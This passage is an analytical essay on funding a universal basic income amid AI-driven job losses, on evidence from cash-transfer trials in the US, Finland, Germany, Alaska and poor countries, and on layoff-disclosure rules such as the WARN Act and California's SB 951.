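| National output | $21,400 | 10.5% |
| Capital income, if its share of output goes from 40% to 60% | $32,100 | 16% |

Linking the payment to prices protects recipients from getting poorer but gives them none of the economic growth, which is strange for a policy meant to share the gains from AI. Growiec and colleagues favour a link to capital income because they expect the owners of chips and robots to collect most of the income in a fully automated economy. They also expect those owners to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

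Linking a basic income to output or capital income would reduce payments in a recession, when people need the money most. A government could soften the drop by basing each year's payment on a five-year average or by holding a reserve, but payments would then rise more slowly in good years.

### Gross cost, net cost and the tax rate

The $3.24 trillion is the gross cost, the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the money that moves from people who pay more in new tax than they receive to people who receive more than they pay. It is much smaller, because most people would both receive the payment and pay new tax.

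Suppose a flat tax covers $16.2 trillion of income, an average of $60,000 per adult. Paying each adult a basic income of $12,000 would then require a tax rate of 20% ($12,000 divided by $60,000). Three single-adult households whose incomes also average $60,000 show how the tax and payment affect people.

| Income | Payment | New tax at 20% | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | +$10,000 |
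| $50,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| $120,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |
| All three | $36,000 | $36,000 | 0 |

In this illustration, the gross cost is $36,000 and the net cost is $12,000, a third as much. The real ratio depends on how unequal incomes are. A single adult gains below $60,000 of income and loses above it, and a couple breaks even at $120,000.

The 20% tax would reduce what everyone keeps from an extra hour of work, which supporters sometimes overlook by treating the net cost as the true cost. The household on $120,000 already pays 22% federal income tax and 7.65% payroll tax on its last dollar, so it would keep about 50 cents of that dollar instead of 70. If people responded by earning or reporting a fifth less, the average taxed income would fall to $48,000 and the rate would have to rise to 25%.

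American households spend about $21 trillion a year, so a tax on all of that spending would have to be about 15% to fund the UBI. A tax on pay and benefits alone would have to be 21% today. If the labour share fell to 29%, that tax would have to rise to 36%, in addition to the taxes workers already owe. A national sales tax on data-centre servers would raise the $35 billion a year estimated earlier, enough for about four days of payments.

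Growiec and colleagues describe a more unusual source of money, from a scenario called Plan A. Countries would cap the total number of robots and AI chips, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Economically, this is a capital tax that funds a UBI. Firms would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay before they built anything. But the plan needs an international agreement and close inspection of the places where firms build.

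In *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, Nicholson estimates that paying every British adult about £400 a month would cost more than £200 billion a year, comparable to the budget of the National Health Service. With about 55 million adults, the cost is £264 billion, nearly 9% of British output, for a payment roughly half the size of the American one. Nicholson adds that taxes would have to rise even if the entire benefit system were scrapped, but that is true only if the state pension is kept, because the other benefits cost too little to pay for the plan. Britain spends over £300 billion a year on benefits including the state pension, so scrapping them all would cover the bill, but a pensioner on about £1,000 a month would drop to £400.

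### Schemes that look similar

A guaranteed income is regular, unconditional cash for a selected group, usually people on low incomes. A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold a fraction of the shortfall, and taxes income above the threshold.

| Scheme | $10,000 household | $50,000 household | $120,000 household | Government pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000, 20% tax | +$10,000 | +$2,000 | −$12,000 | $36,000 |
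| Negative income tax, 20% either side of $60,000 | +$10,000 | +$2,000 | −$12,000 | $12,000 |
| Guaranteed income of $12,000 below $30,000, 6.7% tax | +$11,300 | −$3,300 | −$8,000 | $12,000 |

The UBI and the negative income tax leave every household with the same money but are administered differently. Under a UBI, the government sends everyone a cheque and collects the tax later, so a person who loses a job in March already has the money in April. Under a negative income tax, the government first has to find out that the person's income has fallen. But the negative income tax appears in the budget as a programme a third of the size, which may matter a good deal in a legislature.

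The guaranteed income helps the poorest household most and needs the lowest tax rate, so it is the cheapest way to reduce poverty. Its weakness is that the payment stops abruptly at the cut-off. A worker whose pay rises from $29,000 to $31,000 would lose the $12,000 payment and end up $10,000 worse off. Withdrawing the payment gradually, by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, avoids this sudden loss but acts as a 50% tax on each extra dollar earned by people with little money.

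Universal basic capital gives people an equal stake in productive assets, and they live partly on the return. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal under which large firms would have to hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the population. A firm's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce it. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the stakes. Otherwise indebted households would sell first, richer ones would buy, and ownership would become concentrated again.

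A public wealth fund holds assets on behalf of the state. It may pay dividends to residents, as Alaska's does, or spend the return on something else, and the legislature can later change how the return is used. Under universal basic capital, the dividend belongs to the individual, so a government would have to take away property to stop it.

Either route needs a great deal of capital. If a fund pays out 4% a year, each $1 trillion in it gives every American adult $148 a year. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would take $81 trillion, more than two and a half years of national output. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, mentions a fund that owns half of all shares in AI companies. If those companies were worth $10 trillion, the fund would pay each adult about $740 a year. Such a fund would be a supplement for the first decades, and would grow into a basic income only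 if AI made the shares enormously more valuable.

When people own a stake in capital, their payments rise automatically with capital income. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a UBI funded by a capital tax can produce the same distribution of after-tax income, but a small group still owns the capital and has a permanent reason to hide it, move it or campaign against the tax. Ownership is also risky, because dividends usually fall when share prices crash, and people who can't sell their stake can't use it in an emergency.

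### Whether equal payments reduce inequality

Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income doesn't change how spread out incomes are. If one person earns 20, another earns 80, and each receives 10, the gap between their incomes stays at 60, but the ratio falls from 4 to 3.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 20 and 80 | 30 and 90 |
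| Absolute gap | 60 | 60 |
| Income as a ratio to the mean | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Variance of those ratios | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient (0 means equality) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The claim is true of the absolute gap between incomes but not of their ratios. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes relative to the mean, and by that measure the payment reduces inequality by almost a third. They concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change slightly, but a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 is not slight. The error comes from treating average income as fixed when the payment raises it.

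Their practical point still holds, because the 20 units have to come from somewhere. If each person pays a tax of 10, nothing changes. If a 20% income tax raises the money, the two end up with 26 and 74, and the gap narrows on every measure. If the government prints the money and output doesn't rise, prices rise by a fifth, and the incomes of 30 and 90 buy what 25 and 75 used to buy. Printing money therefore works like an income tax of about 17%, provided wages don't catch up with prices. A payment out of oil revenue or foreign companies' profits would reduce relative inequality without taking anything from either person.

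### Whether AI profits could pay for it alone

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI with no new taxes and no new kinds of job. The starting point is a budget condition:

B/Y ≤ Θ(1 − c)R

B/Y is the cost of the UBI as a share of national output. R is the share of income that goes to the capital doing automated tasks. Θ is the part of that income the public receives, through taxes or ownership, and c is the fraction lost to operating costs. Nayebi then ties R to γ, the productivity of AI on automated tasks compared with the automation that came before it. The UBI is affordable when γ is at least

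γ* = [ (B/Y) / (Θ(1 − c) · a^(1−ρ) · A^ρ · κ^ρ) ]^σ

Here a is the share of tasks that machines do, A is general productivity and κ is the capital stock measured in years of output. The constant σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. Nayebi sets σ at 0.66, which makes tasks complements, so the tasks that people still do limit how much the automated ones can add to output.

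Nayebi also assumes that machines do a fixed 42% of tasks, no new jobs appear, households save 22% of output, and the UBI costs 11% of output, based on a 2019 estimate of $3.1 trillion. The public share Θ is 14.5%, about the effective US tax rate on company profits. Costs take 50% to 60%, based partly on a report of OpenAI's margins. With these numbers, Nayebi finds a threshold of five to six times the productivity of earlier automation. AI would pass it around 2028 if its capability doubled every year, and around 2052 if doubling took ten years.

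These dates can't be right, because they break the budget condition. With Θ at 14.5% and costs at 60%, the public keeps 5.8% of what the capital earns. Even if the owners of AI received the entire national income, the government would collect 5.8% of output, about half the cost of the UBI. At Nayebi's threshold, capital would have to earn about 190% of national income. The formula allows this because it doesn't cap R at 100%.

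Nayebi's way of adding AI to the production formula also has the odd effect that more capable AI can reduce a country's output. With ρ at −1, half the tasks automated and one unit each of capital and labour, raising AI capability (γ) from 1 to 2 cuts output from 2 to 0.8.

Under the budget condition alone, Θ would have to be about 37% to fund the UBI if capital earned 60% of national income and half of the public's share went on costs. Θ would still have to be 22% if capital earned all national income. So a UBI that relies on AI profits needs a much larger public share than today's company tax provides, however capable AI becomes.

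Nayebi also finds that a monopoly in AI makes a UBI easier to fund, because competition shrinks the profits that the government can tax. The accounting is correct, but it is a bad reason to protect a monopoly, since competition passes the gain to customers without any tax or payment system.

### The case for a basic income

The strongest argument for a UBI is that it also reaches applicants who are never hired. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a related point in an interview for *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026). Unemployment insurance depends on a record of past work, so young people and the long-term unemployed may not qualify. Nobody yet knows how many people AI will put out of work or for how long, and a payment to everyone doesn't require the government to predict either.

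A universal basic income (UBI) doesn't require anyone to prove why a job disappeared. Paying it requires a list of adults and their bank details, but the taxes that fund it are as complicated as any others.

A UBI may also strengthen workers' bargaining position. Someone with $6,000 in savings and expenses of $2,500 a month can go without pay for about ten weeks. With a UBI of $1,000 a month, the savings last four months, which is long enough to turn down a bad offer or finish a short course. But a UBI could either raise or lower wages. Because the payment continues after a person takes a job, some people will accept lower pay for work they like, and employers may offer less as a result.

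Mureithi argues for starting a basic income before jobs disappear, as does Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German basic-income organisation that Mureithi cites. A payment system that is already running can respond immediately to a sudden recession. Waiting saves several trillion dollars if the job losses never come, so a smaller payment that lawmakers can increase later is an attractive compromise.

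### Objections and replies

No country has a permanent UBI, and when Switzerland held a referendum on one in 2016, more than three-quarters of voters rejected it. Cost is the usual objection. Nicholson describes the higher taxes as giving with one hand and taking away with the other. In the three-household example, that is true of $24,000 of the $36,000, which goes back to the people who paid it. The other $12,000 is redistributed, which is the purpose of the plan. A stronger version of the objection is that the plan raises the tax rate on each extra dollar of income by 20 percentage points, which a guaranteed income for fewer people would largely avoid.

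Critics also fear that governments will pay for a UBI by cutting benefits for disabled people, tenants or parents. A rule that the change must leave nobody worse off would prevent this, but it would also reduce the savings and so require a higher tax rate. A plan that promises both a low tax rate and full protection for existing claimants should include the calculations behind it.

Nicholson expects extra cash to push up prices for housing, health care and energy, where supply can't expand quickly. A tax-funded UBI moves spending power from some people to others, so it adds less to total demand than this objection implies. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income on rent, so the transfer could still push rents up. If a landlord in a city that builds few homes raises the rent from $1,200 to $1,300, the increase takes a tenth of one tenant's $1,000 monthly payment. Building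 more homes would help limit rent increases, but a UBI wouldn't itself increase construction.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If a handful of companies earn most of the income and pay most of the tax, everyone else depends on their continued cooperation. Nicholson warns of turning citizens into "passive beneficiaries", and Marinescu worries that the winners will later ask why they should pay for other people's problems. This dependence would be smaller with a broad tax on spending, with stakes that individuals own, or if the law passed before anyone knew who the winners would be. A universal payment also creates a large group of voters with a reason to defend it, and two of the three households in the example gain from it.

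A final objection is that work gives people purpose, company and a routine as well as pay. Nicholson says most people polled would rather work. A UBI doesn't stop anyone from working, and Rogelberg says participants in trials with smaller groups have mostly kept their jobs. A temporary trial can't show what a lifelong payment would do, however. For someone whose occupation has vanished, the realistic comparison is between being unemployed with $1,000 a month and being unemployed without it. Still, $1,000 a month would replace only part of the dismissed claims workers' $5,000 monthly pay, and it wouldn't replace the purpose, company or routine of their jobs.

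### What Altman, Musk and ministers have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was once among the best-known supporters of a UBI and put $14 million into testing it. Nicholson reports that in the spring of 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in it "as much". According to Knight, he now thinks fixed cash payments alone are not enough, and prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share in AI's computing capacity. OpenAI has published a paper proposing a public wealth fund and better unemployment insurance.

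Wealth funds have advantages over cash, as the comparison above shows. Basic compute is less convincing as an income. People would have to sell their computing time to pay rent, and its price keeps falling. The plan would also give every citizen a reason to use products like those of OpenAI, which sells computing.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, instead promises more than a basic payment. "There will be universal high income," Musk says, and "no need to save money", because AI and robots will make work optional within 10 to 20 years. He has also called universal income the "best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". But he has given few details about how much the payment would be or who would fund it. If "high" means $60,000 per adult, and the payment takes the same 10.5% of output as the $12,000 version, the economy would have to be five times its present size. Getting there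 in 15 years would take growth of more than 11% a year. No law provides for such a payment, so anyone who stopped saving on Musk's advice would be relying on both that growth and future legislation.

In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country would have to "soft-land" the industries that AI removes, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining. Rogelberg reports that Stockwood said the government was considering the idea, and that he had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. His remarks were far from being legislation, and he named no amount.

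German ministers have also become more open to the idea, although their party, the centre-right CDU, officially opposes it. At the government's digital summit in November 2026, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether job losses from AI would make a basic income necessary. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that Merz said he had always been reserved about it and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, goes further. The news site osna.fm reports that he named a UBI as part of the solution, while insisting that people need a purposeful activity and can't just sit at home watching videos. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that he was still considering the idea in October.

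Wildberger has also called for a tax on AI revenue, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). A basic income of €1,000 a month for Germany's 70 million or so adults would cost €840 billion a year. A 10% tax on AI sales would raise that much only if companies sold €8.4 trillion of AI services a year in Germany, nearly twice the country's current output.

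## Reading the evidence from cash payments

Supporters of a basic income expect cash to make people healthier and freer, while critics expect it to make them stop working. Researchers have tested both ideas by paying people and comparing them with others who got little or nothing. In rich countries, recipients mostly kept their jobs but worked slightly less, while in poor countries they often worked more. But charities or governments funded these trials with outside money, and none took place while AI was removing large numbers of jobs.

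### Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a non-profit whose work Sam Altman helped to fund, organised the most detailed recent trial in the United States. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month, with the amounts assigned at random. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment added about 40%.

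The table gives the effects on work from the January 2026 revision of the main paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The last column is a 95% range calculated from the paper's standard errors. True effects outside that range would fit the data poorly.

| Outcome | Effect of the payment | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants in work | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
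| Participant's hours per week | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Participant's and partner's hours combined | −2.5 | −4.1 to −0.9 |
| Participant's wages per year | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |

For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, including a 16-cent fall in the participant's own income. People used most of the extra time for leisure.

This trial also gives little support to the idea that a basic income helps people hold out for a better job. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the 7.8 months typical of the control group, but the jobs they then took were no better. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications every three months than the control group, which sent 5.5. That difference could be due to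 chance.

Recipients' measured spending rose by about $285 a month, mostly on everyday goods and services. The true increase is probably larger, because surveys miss some spending and recipients saved very little.

The health results are disappointing. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large improvements in stress and food security that disappeared after the first year. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and went to hospital and the dentist more often, but their physical health did not improve. Three years may be too short to see a benefit in people with an average age of 30. The trial's estimate of the effect on deaths is also too imprecise to be of much use, since its range includes a fall of 79%.

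### Finland

Finland's benefits agency, Kela, paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 in 2017 and 2018 (Kela, *Basic income experiment*, 2020). The payment replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so people who stayed out of work received no more than before. Those who found a job kept the €560 on top of their pay.

The Finnish trial therefore mainly tested incentives to work, whereas the American one tested extra money. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that the Finnish trial cut the participation tax rate by 23 percentage points for full-time work. This rate is the share of a person's pay from a new job that is lost to tax and withdrawn benefits. On a job paying €2,000 a month, a 23-point cut is worth €460 a month.

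This large change in incentives had little effect. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which worked about 49 days. Verho and colleagues estimated that the difference was between −2.3 and +5.4 days. Recipients also didn't work less, even though they no longer had to look for a job to get their money.

The second year looks better but is harder to interpret. According to Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*, recipients worked 78 days on average between November 2017 and October 2018, a gain of 6 days. But in 2018 the government also introduced an "activation model" for unemployment benefits, so the comparison mixes the effects of two policies.

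### Germany

From 2021, the organisation Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, while researchers followed another 1,580 who didn't get the money. Participants lived alone, were aged 21 to 40 and had take-home incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. More than two million people had applied.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between recipients and the comparison group in the share of people with jobs, and could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points either way. Recipients reported working 1.3 hours less a week, the same reduction as in the American trial. About 3% switched to part-time work, though that estimate could be due to chance, and enrolment in training or education rose by about 3%. Recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to change jobs. The government lost about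 €90 a month in taxes and social insurance for each recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, but the range for this estimate includes zero. According to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), both the public and academic experts had predicted a much larger effect on work.

The German and American results on employment are compatible, because a true fall of three points would fit both ranges. With only 107 recipients, the German trial was too small to detect a fall of that size.

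The wellbeing results do conflict. The March 2026 update of *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that German recipients' mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, and their life satisfaction by 0.43. On average, 91% of the combined gain remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after payments stopped. The American trial rules out an average gain in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations. German recipients also saved about a third of the money and gave away 7% to 8% of it.

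### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska has paid residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend from its oil-financed Permanent Fund since 1982. The dividend is the closest thing in the United States to a permanent universal payment, but it came to only $1,606 in 2019, about 13% of $12,000.

Everyone in Alaska gets the money, so the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu built a comparison group from other states. Bernhard and colleagues report that Jones and Marinescu found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work.

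The first result is less reassuring than it sounds because the payment is small. If Alaskans reacted as strongly to each dollar as the recipients in Texas and Illinois did, employment would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. That is hard to detect in one state when many other things affect its economy. Dividends spent in local shops and restaurants may also create jobs that make up for some people working less.

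### Cash in poor countries

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poor countries, is paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi. *The World’s Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that this sum is roughly a year's output per person. In one village, people have bought sewing machines and goats and opened a food stall. Dennis Egger, an Oxford economist who has studied the charity's programmes, finds that each dollar generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only slight price rises.

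Much larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. An analysis of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries found gains on ten of thirteen outcomes. The ten included income, food security, psychological wellbeing and the amount of work people did. Knight (2026) reprints the analysis's abstract in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*.

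In GiveDirectly's long-running trial in Kenya, some villages get monthly payments for twelve years, others get them for two years, and others get a lump sum. In the early results, people didn't work less overall, but some moved from paid jobs into their own small businesses.

Cash payments increase work in poor places partly because people can buy things that help them earn more, such as a tailor's first sewing machine. A shop assistant in Dallas rarely has an equivalent purchase available. Recipients in the American trial became more interested in starting a business, but the estimated effect on starting one was close to zero.

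### Why the results differ

| Place | Payment | Compared with earlier income | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Adds about 40% | 4.1 points fewer people in work |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for 3 years | Adds 46% to 110% | No change in employment, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland | €560 a month for 2 years | Adds nothing while unemployed | 1.5 more days in the first year |
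| Alaska | $1,606 in 2019, paid yearly | Adds little | No change in employment, more part-time work |
| Poor countries | Varies | Often adds a great deal | More work on average |

The size of the payment explains some of the differences. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with three other American trials that paid people monthly. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, people received $400 a month for nine months, or $3,600 in total, and the payments had no significant effect on work. In Compton, California, households received about $10,800 over two years, and their income from other sources fell moderately. But the Baby's First Years trial paid low-income new mothers up to $24,000 over six years without any detectable effect on their employment, so larger payments don't always reduce work.

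In Texas and Illinois, recipients above the poverty line cut their earnings more than those below it. The cut was also larger among recipients in their twenties and those without a degree, though these comparisons are less reliable than the main result.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German recipients gained more wellbeing because each had sole control of the money. The American households had three members on average, so $1,000 came to about $330 per person. The Germans also had health insurance and a stronger safety net. This explanation is reasonable, but no trial has tested it directly by paying both people living alone and families in the same country.

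### How to check a pilot

The first thing to look for is a control group. Mureithi's *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (2026) reports that 53 residents in the Massachusetts town received the payment for a year, and everyone who had been behind on rent caught up. They were also in a coaching programme, and some might have caught up anyway. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review by an advocacy group, includes a Seattle pilot in which employment rose from 37% to 66%. This before-and-after figure doesn't show how many people would have found work without the cash. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose in both the treatment and control groups, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the payment increased earnings.

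A pilot also needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose 60% of participants would normally have a job. With 100 recipients and 100 controls, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 points, so the pilot would probably miss a true four-point fall in employment. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, chance would usually produce a gap of less than four points.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of those trials paid at least 500 people, and a simple average gives a tiny pilot as much weight as a large one.

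A trial's result can be distorted if people drop out of its two groups at different rates. The Nomad Today reports that 31% of recipients in the Finnish trial answered the wellbeing survey but only 20% of the control group did. If half of each group were content, and gratitude led 42% of content recipients to answer while only 20% of everyone else did, the survey would show 68% of recipients and 50% of controls as content, although the money had made no difference. Response rates were much higher in the American trial, at 96% or more in its main surveys. In the final one, the two groups' rates differed by only 3.2 points, according to Vivalt and colleagues.

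Official records are usually a better guide to employment than people's own answers, though they miss informal work. In the American trial, employment fell by 2.3 percentage points according to the surveys alone and by 6.6 according to the official records alone. One possible reason for the gap is that recipients came to value work more and were reluctant to say they had stopped. The current estimate, a fall of 4.1 points, combines both sources. The first version of the paper, which Vivalt and colleagues released in July 2024, put the fall at 2.0 points.

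Public debate has lagged behind the evidence. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, still gives only the early estimate of 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours of work a week. That estimate has barely changed, but it leaves out the fall in employment and the reduction in partners' hours.

Finally, researchers should choose their outcomes in advance. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes of a payment that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by the usual standard. Vivalt and colleagues registered their main outcomes before the results came in and corrected for the number of tests. The drop in partners' hours was not one of those outcomes, so it deserves more caution than the drop in participants' own hours. The German findings on saving and giving, which the researchers describe as exploratory, also deserve more caution.

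### Taxes

Trials give people money without taxing anyone in the trial to pay for it. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by researchers who evaluated the German pilot, points out that if a progressive income tax funded the payments, only people with low earnings would gain overall.

For people who gain overall, a national scheme would probably reduce work more than the trials suggest, because they would have the extra cash, as in the trials, and would also keep less of each extra dollar they earned. For people who lose overall, the higher tax rate would make work less rewarding, but having less money would give them a reason to work more.

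In the Finnish trial, a 23-point increase in the reward for taking a job hardly changed how much people worked, so a 20-point decrease from higher taxes might not change it much either. But the participants were unemployed, and many may have had trouble finding work at any tax rate. Workers with good jobs and flexible hours could react more. *The Finnish basic income experiment*, from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, also argues that no realistic national policy could improve incentives as much as the trial did.

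People's response to the extra cash alone would have only a small effect on the budget. If each $12,000 payment reduced other income by 28 cents on the dollar, that income would fall from an average of $60,000 per adult to about $56,600. The flat tax needed to fund the payment would rise from 20% to 21.2%, not counting any reaction to the tax itself.

### Prices and rents

A few hundred recipients in a large city can't push up its rents, but a national payment might, so the trials probably overstate how much better off it would make tenants. Prices rose only slightly in the villages Egger studied, which is encouraging, but a village can increase its output of food or clothing faster than a crowded city can build homes.

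The $2.50 of activity per dollar wouldn't carry over to a tax-funded scheme either, because donors brought that money in from outside.

### A permanent promise

Someone who knows the payment will stop in three years has a reason to keep a job, or at least to stay employable. A permanent payment could therefore reduce work more than the trials did. In Texas and Illinois, the effect on work grew over time and then seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients began looking harder for jobs.

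The difference may be modest. Three years of payments come to $36,000, and someone who spread that over 40 years would have only $900 a year. Recipients instead treated the money as ordinary monthly income and spent nearly all of it, so they may have behaved much as they would have with a permanent payment.

A temporary payment could also exaggerate the effect, since someone who wants to take a year off or go back to college has a reason to do it while the money lasts. The twelve-year payments in Kenya can help separate these possibilities, but Kenyan villages are very different from American cities.

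### A labour market that is losing jobs

The trials mostly added cash to people's existing incomes, whereas workers who lose their jobs to AI would use it to replace lost wages. In the American trial, the average household's income rose from about $2,500 a month to $3,500, not counting any earnings lost by working less. The income of a single worker dismissed from the claims office would fall from $5,000 a month to $1,000.

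This difference could push the results either way. When jobs are scarce, a person who works less leaves an opening for someone else, so the loss of output would be smaller than in the trials. People reduced their work more in Texas than in Illinois, and employment grew faster in Texas. One explanation is that people are more willing to leave a job when they expect to find another. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and the two states differ in other ways.

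The wellbeing gains are less likely to carry over. The German recipients were not unemployed when the trial began, and Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to their improved mental health. Unemployed people in Finland did report greater life satisfaction, but most participants didn't answer the survey.

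## Writing a job-protection rule

A basic income of $1,000 a month would leave a dismissed claims worker $4,000 a month short of their old wage. Job-protection rules try to preserve the wage, or to slow its loss and make the employer share the cost. They range from requiring the employer to fill in a form to banning the use of AI for the task. The table applies eight of these rules, ordered roughly from mildest to strictest, to the claims office, which gains $2 million a year by replacing 50 of its 100 workers.

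| Instrument | What it involves | Cost at the claims office | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The employer reports layoffs due to AI | Paperwork | Office |
| Advance notice | 60 days' warning | $329,000 of delayed gain | Office |
| Severance | Six months' pay | $1.5 million once | Office |
| Retention credit | A tax credit for keeping staff | $2 million to $4 million a year | Government |
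| Short-time work | Shorter hours, with the state replacing part of the lost pay | $1.8 million a year | Government |
| Layoff tax | $20,000 per dismissal | $1 million once | Office |
| Just-cause rule | Replacement by AI is not a legal ground for dismissal | $2 million a year | Office |
| Human-task rule | A person must do the work | $2 million a year | Office, then customers |

Wage insurance is a ninth option. It protects the worker's income and lets the job go.

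### Notice and disclosure

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), gives the thresholds. The federal Act covers employers with at least 100 full-time staff that dismiss 50 or more people at a site within 30 days, if those people make up a third of the workforce there. The claims office only just qualifies, and would owe no notice if it dismissed 49 people. California's version covers any layoff of 50 people at a workplace with 75 staff.

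During the 60 days, the office pays the 50 workers about $493,000 in wages but saves two months of the AI bill, so the delay costs it about $329,000. An employer that skips the notice can owe up to 60 days' back pay, so ignoring the Act saves little.

The European Union's directive on collective redundancies also requires employers to consult. An employer that plans to dismiss a tenth of the staff at a workplace of 100 to 299 people within 30 days must discuss with workers' representatives how to avoid or reduce the dismissals, but it doesn't have to reach agreement.

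Several American states have added a question about AI to the layoff notice. In March 2025, New York added a box for "technological innovation or automation" to the form employers file 90 days before layoffs, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers that give notice under the federal WARN Act have had to tell the state whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change, according to the National Law Review.

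California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar bill, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026), if AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say so at the top of the notice, list the job functions the technology will take over and name the type of system. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the penalties have not changed, so an employer faces no new fine for leaving AI out of the notice. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives July 2027 as the start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so employers planning layoffs for early 2027 should confirm the date.

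Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and members of the House introduced a version in June 2026.

New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require yearly estimates of the jobs that companies eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI. It covers businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026).

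### What counts as replacement by AI

Employers describe layoffs differently to investors and to the state. They attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, but Giella reports that New York has received no layoff notice citing AI since it added an AI checkbox to its form. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, cited by the California committee, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders respond better to it. Announcements therefore probably overstate AI's role, while the forms understate it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says the checkbox will achieve little without clear guidance.

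The wording of the test affects how many layoffs it covers. An earlier version of SB 951 covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that nobody could establish this, since layoffs usually have several causes. The committee agreed and widened the test to "in whole or in substantial part". A test of "in part" would cover nearly every layoff at a firm that uses AI, and the resulting statistics would mean little.

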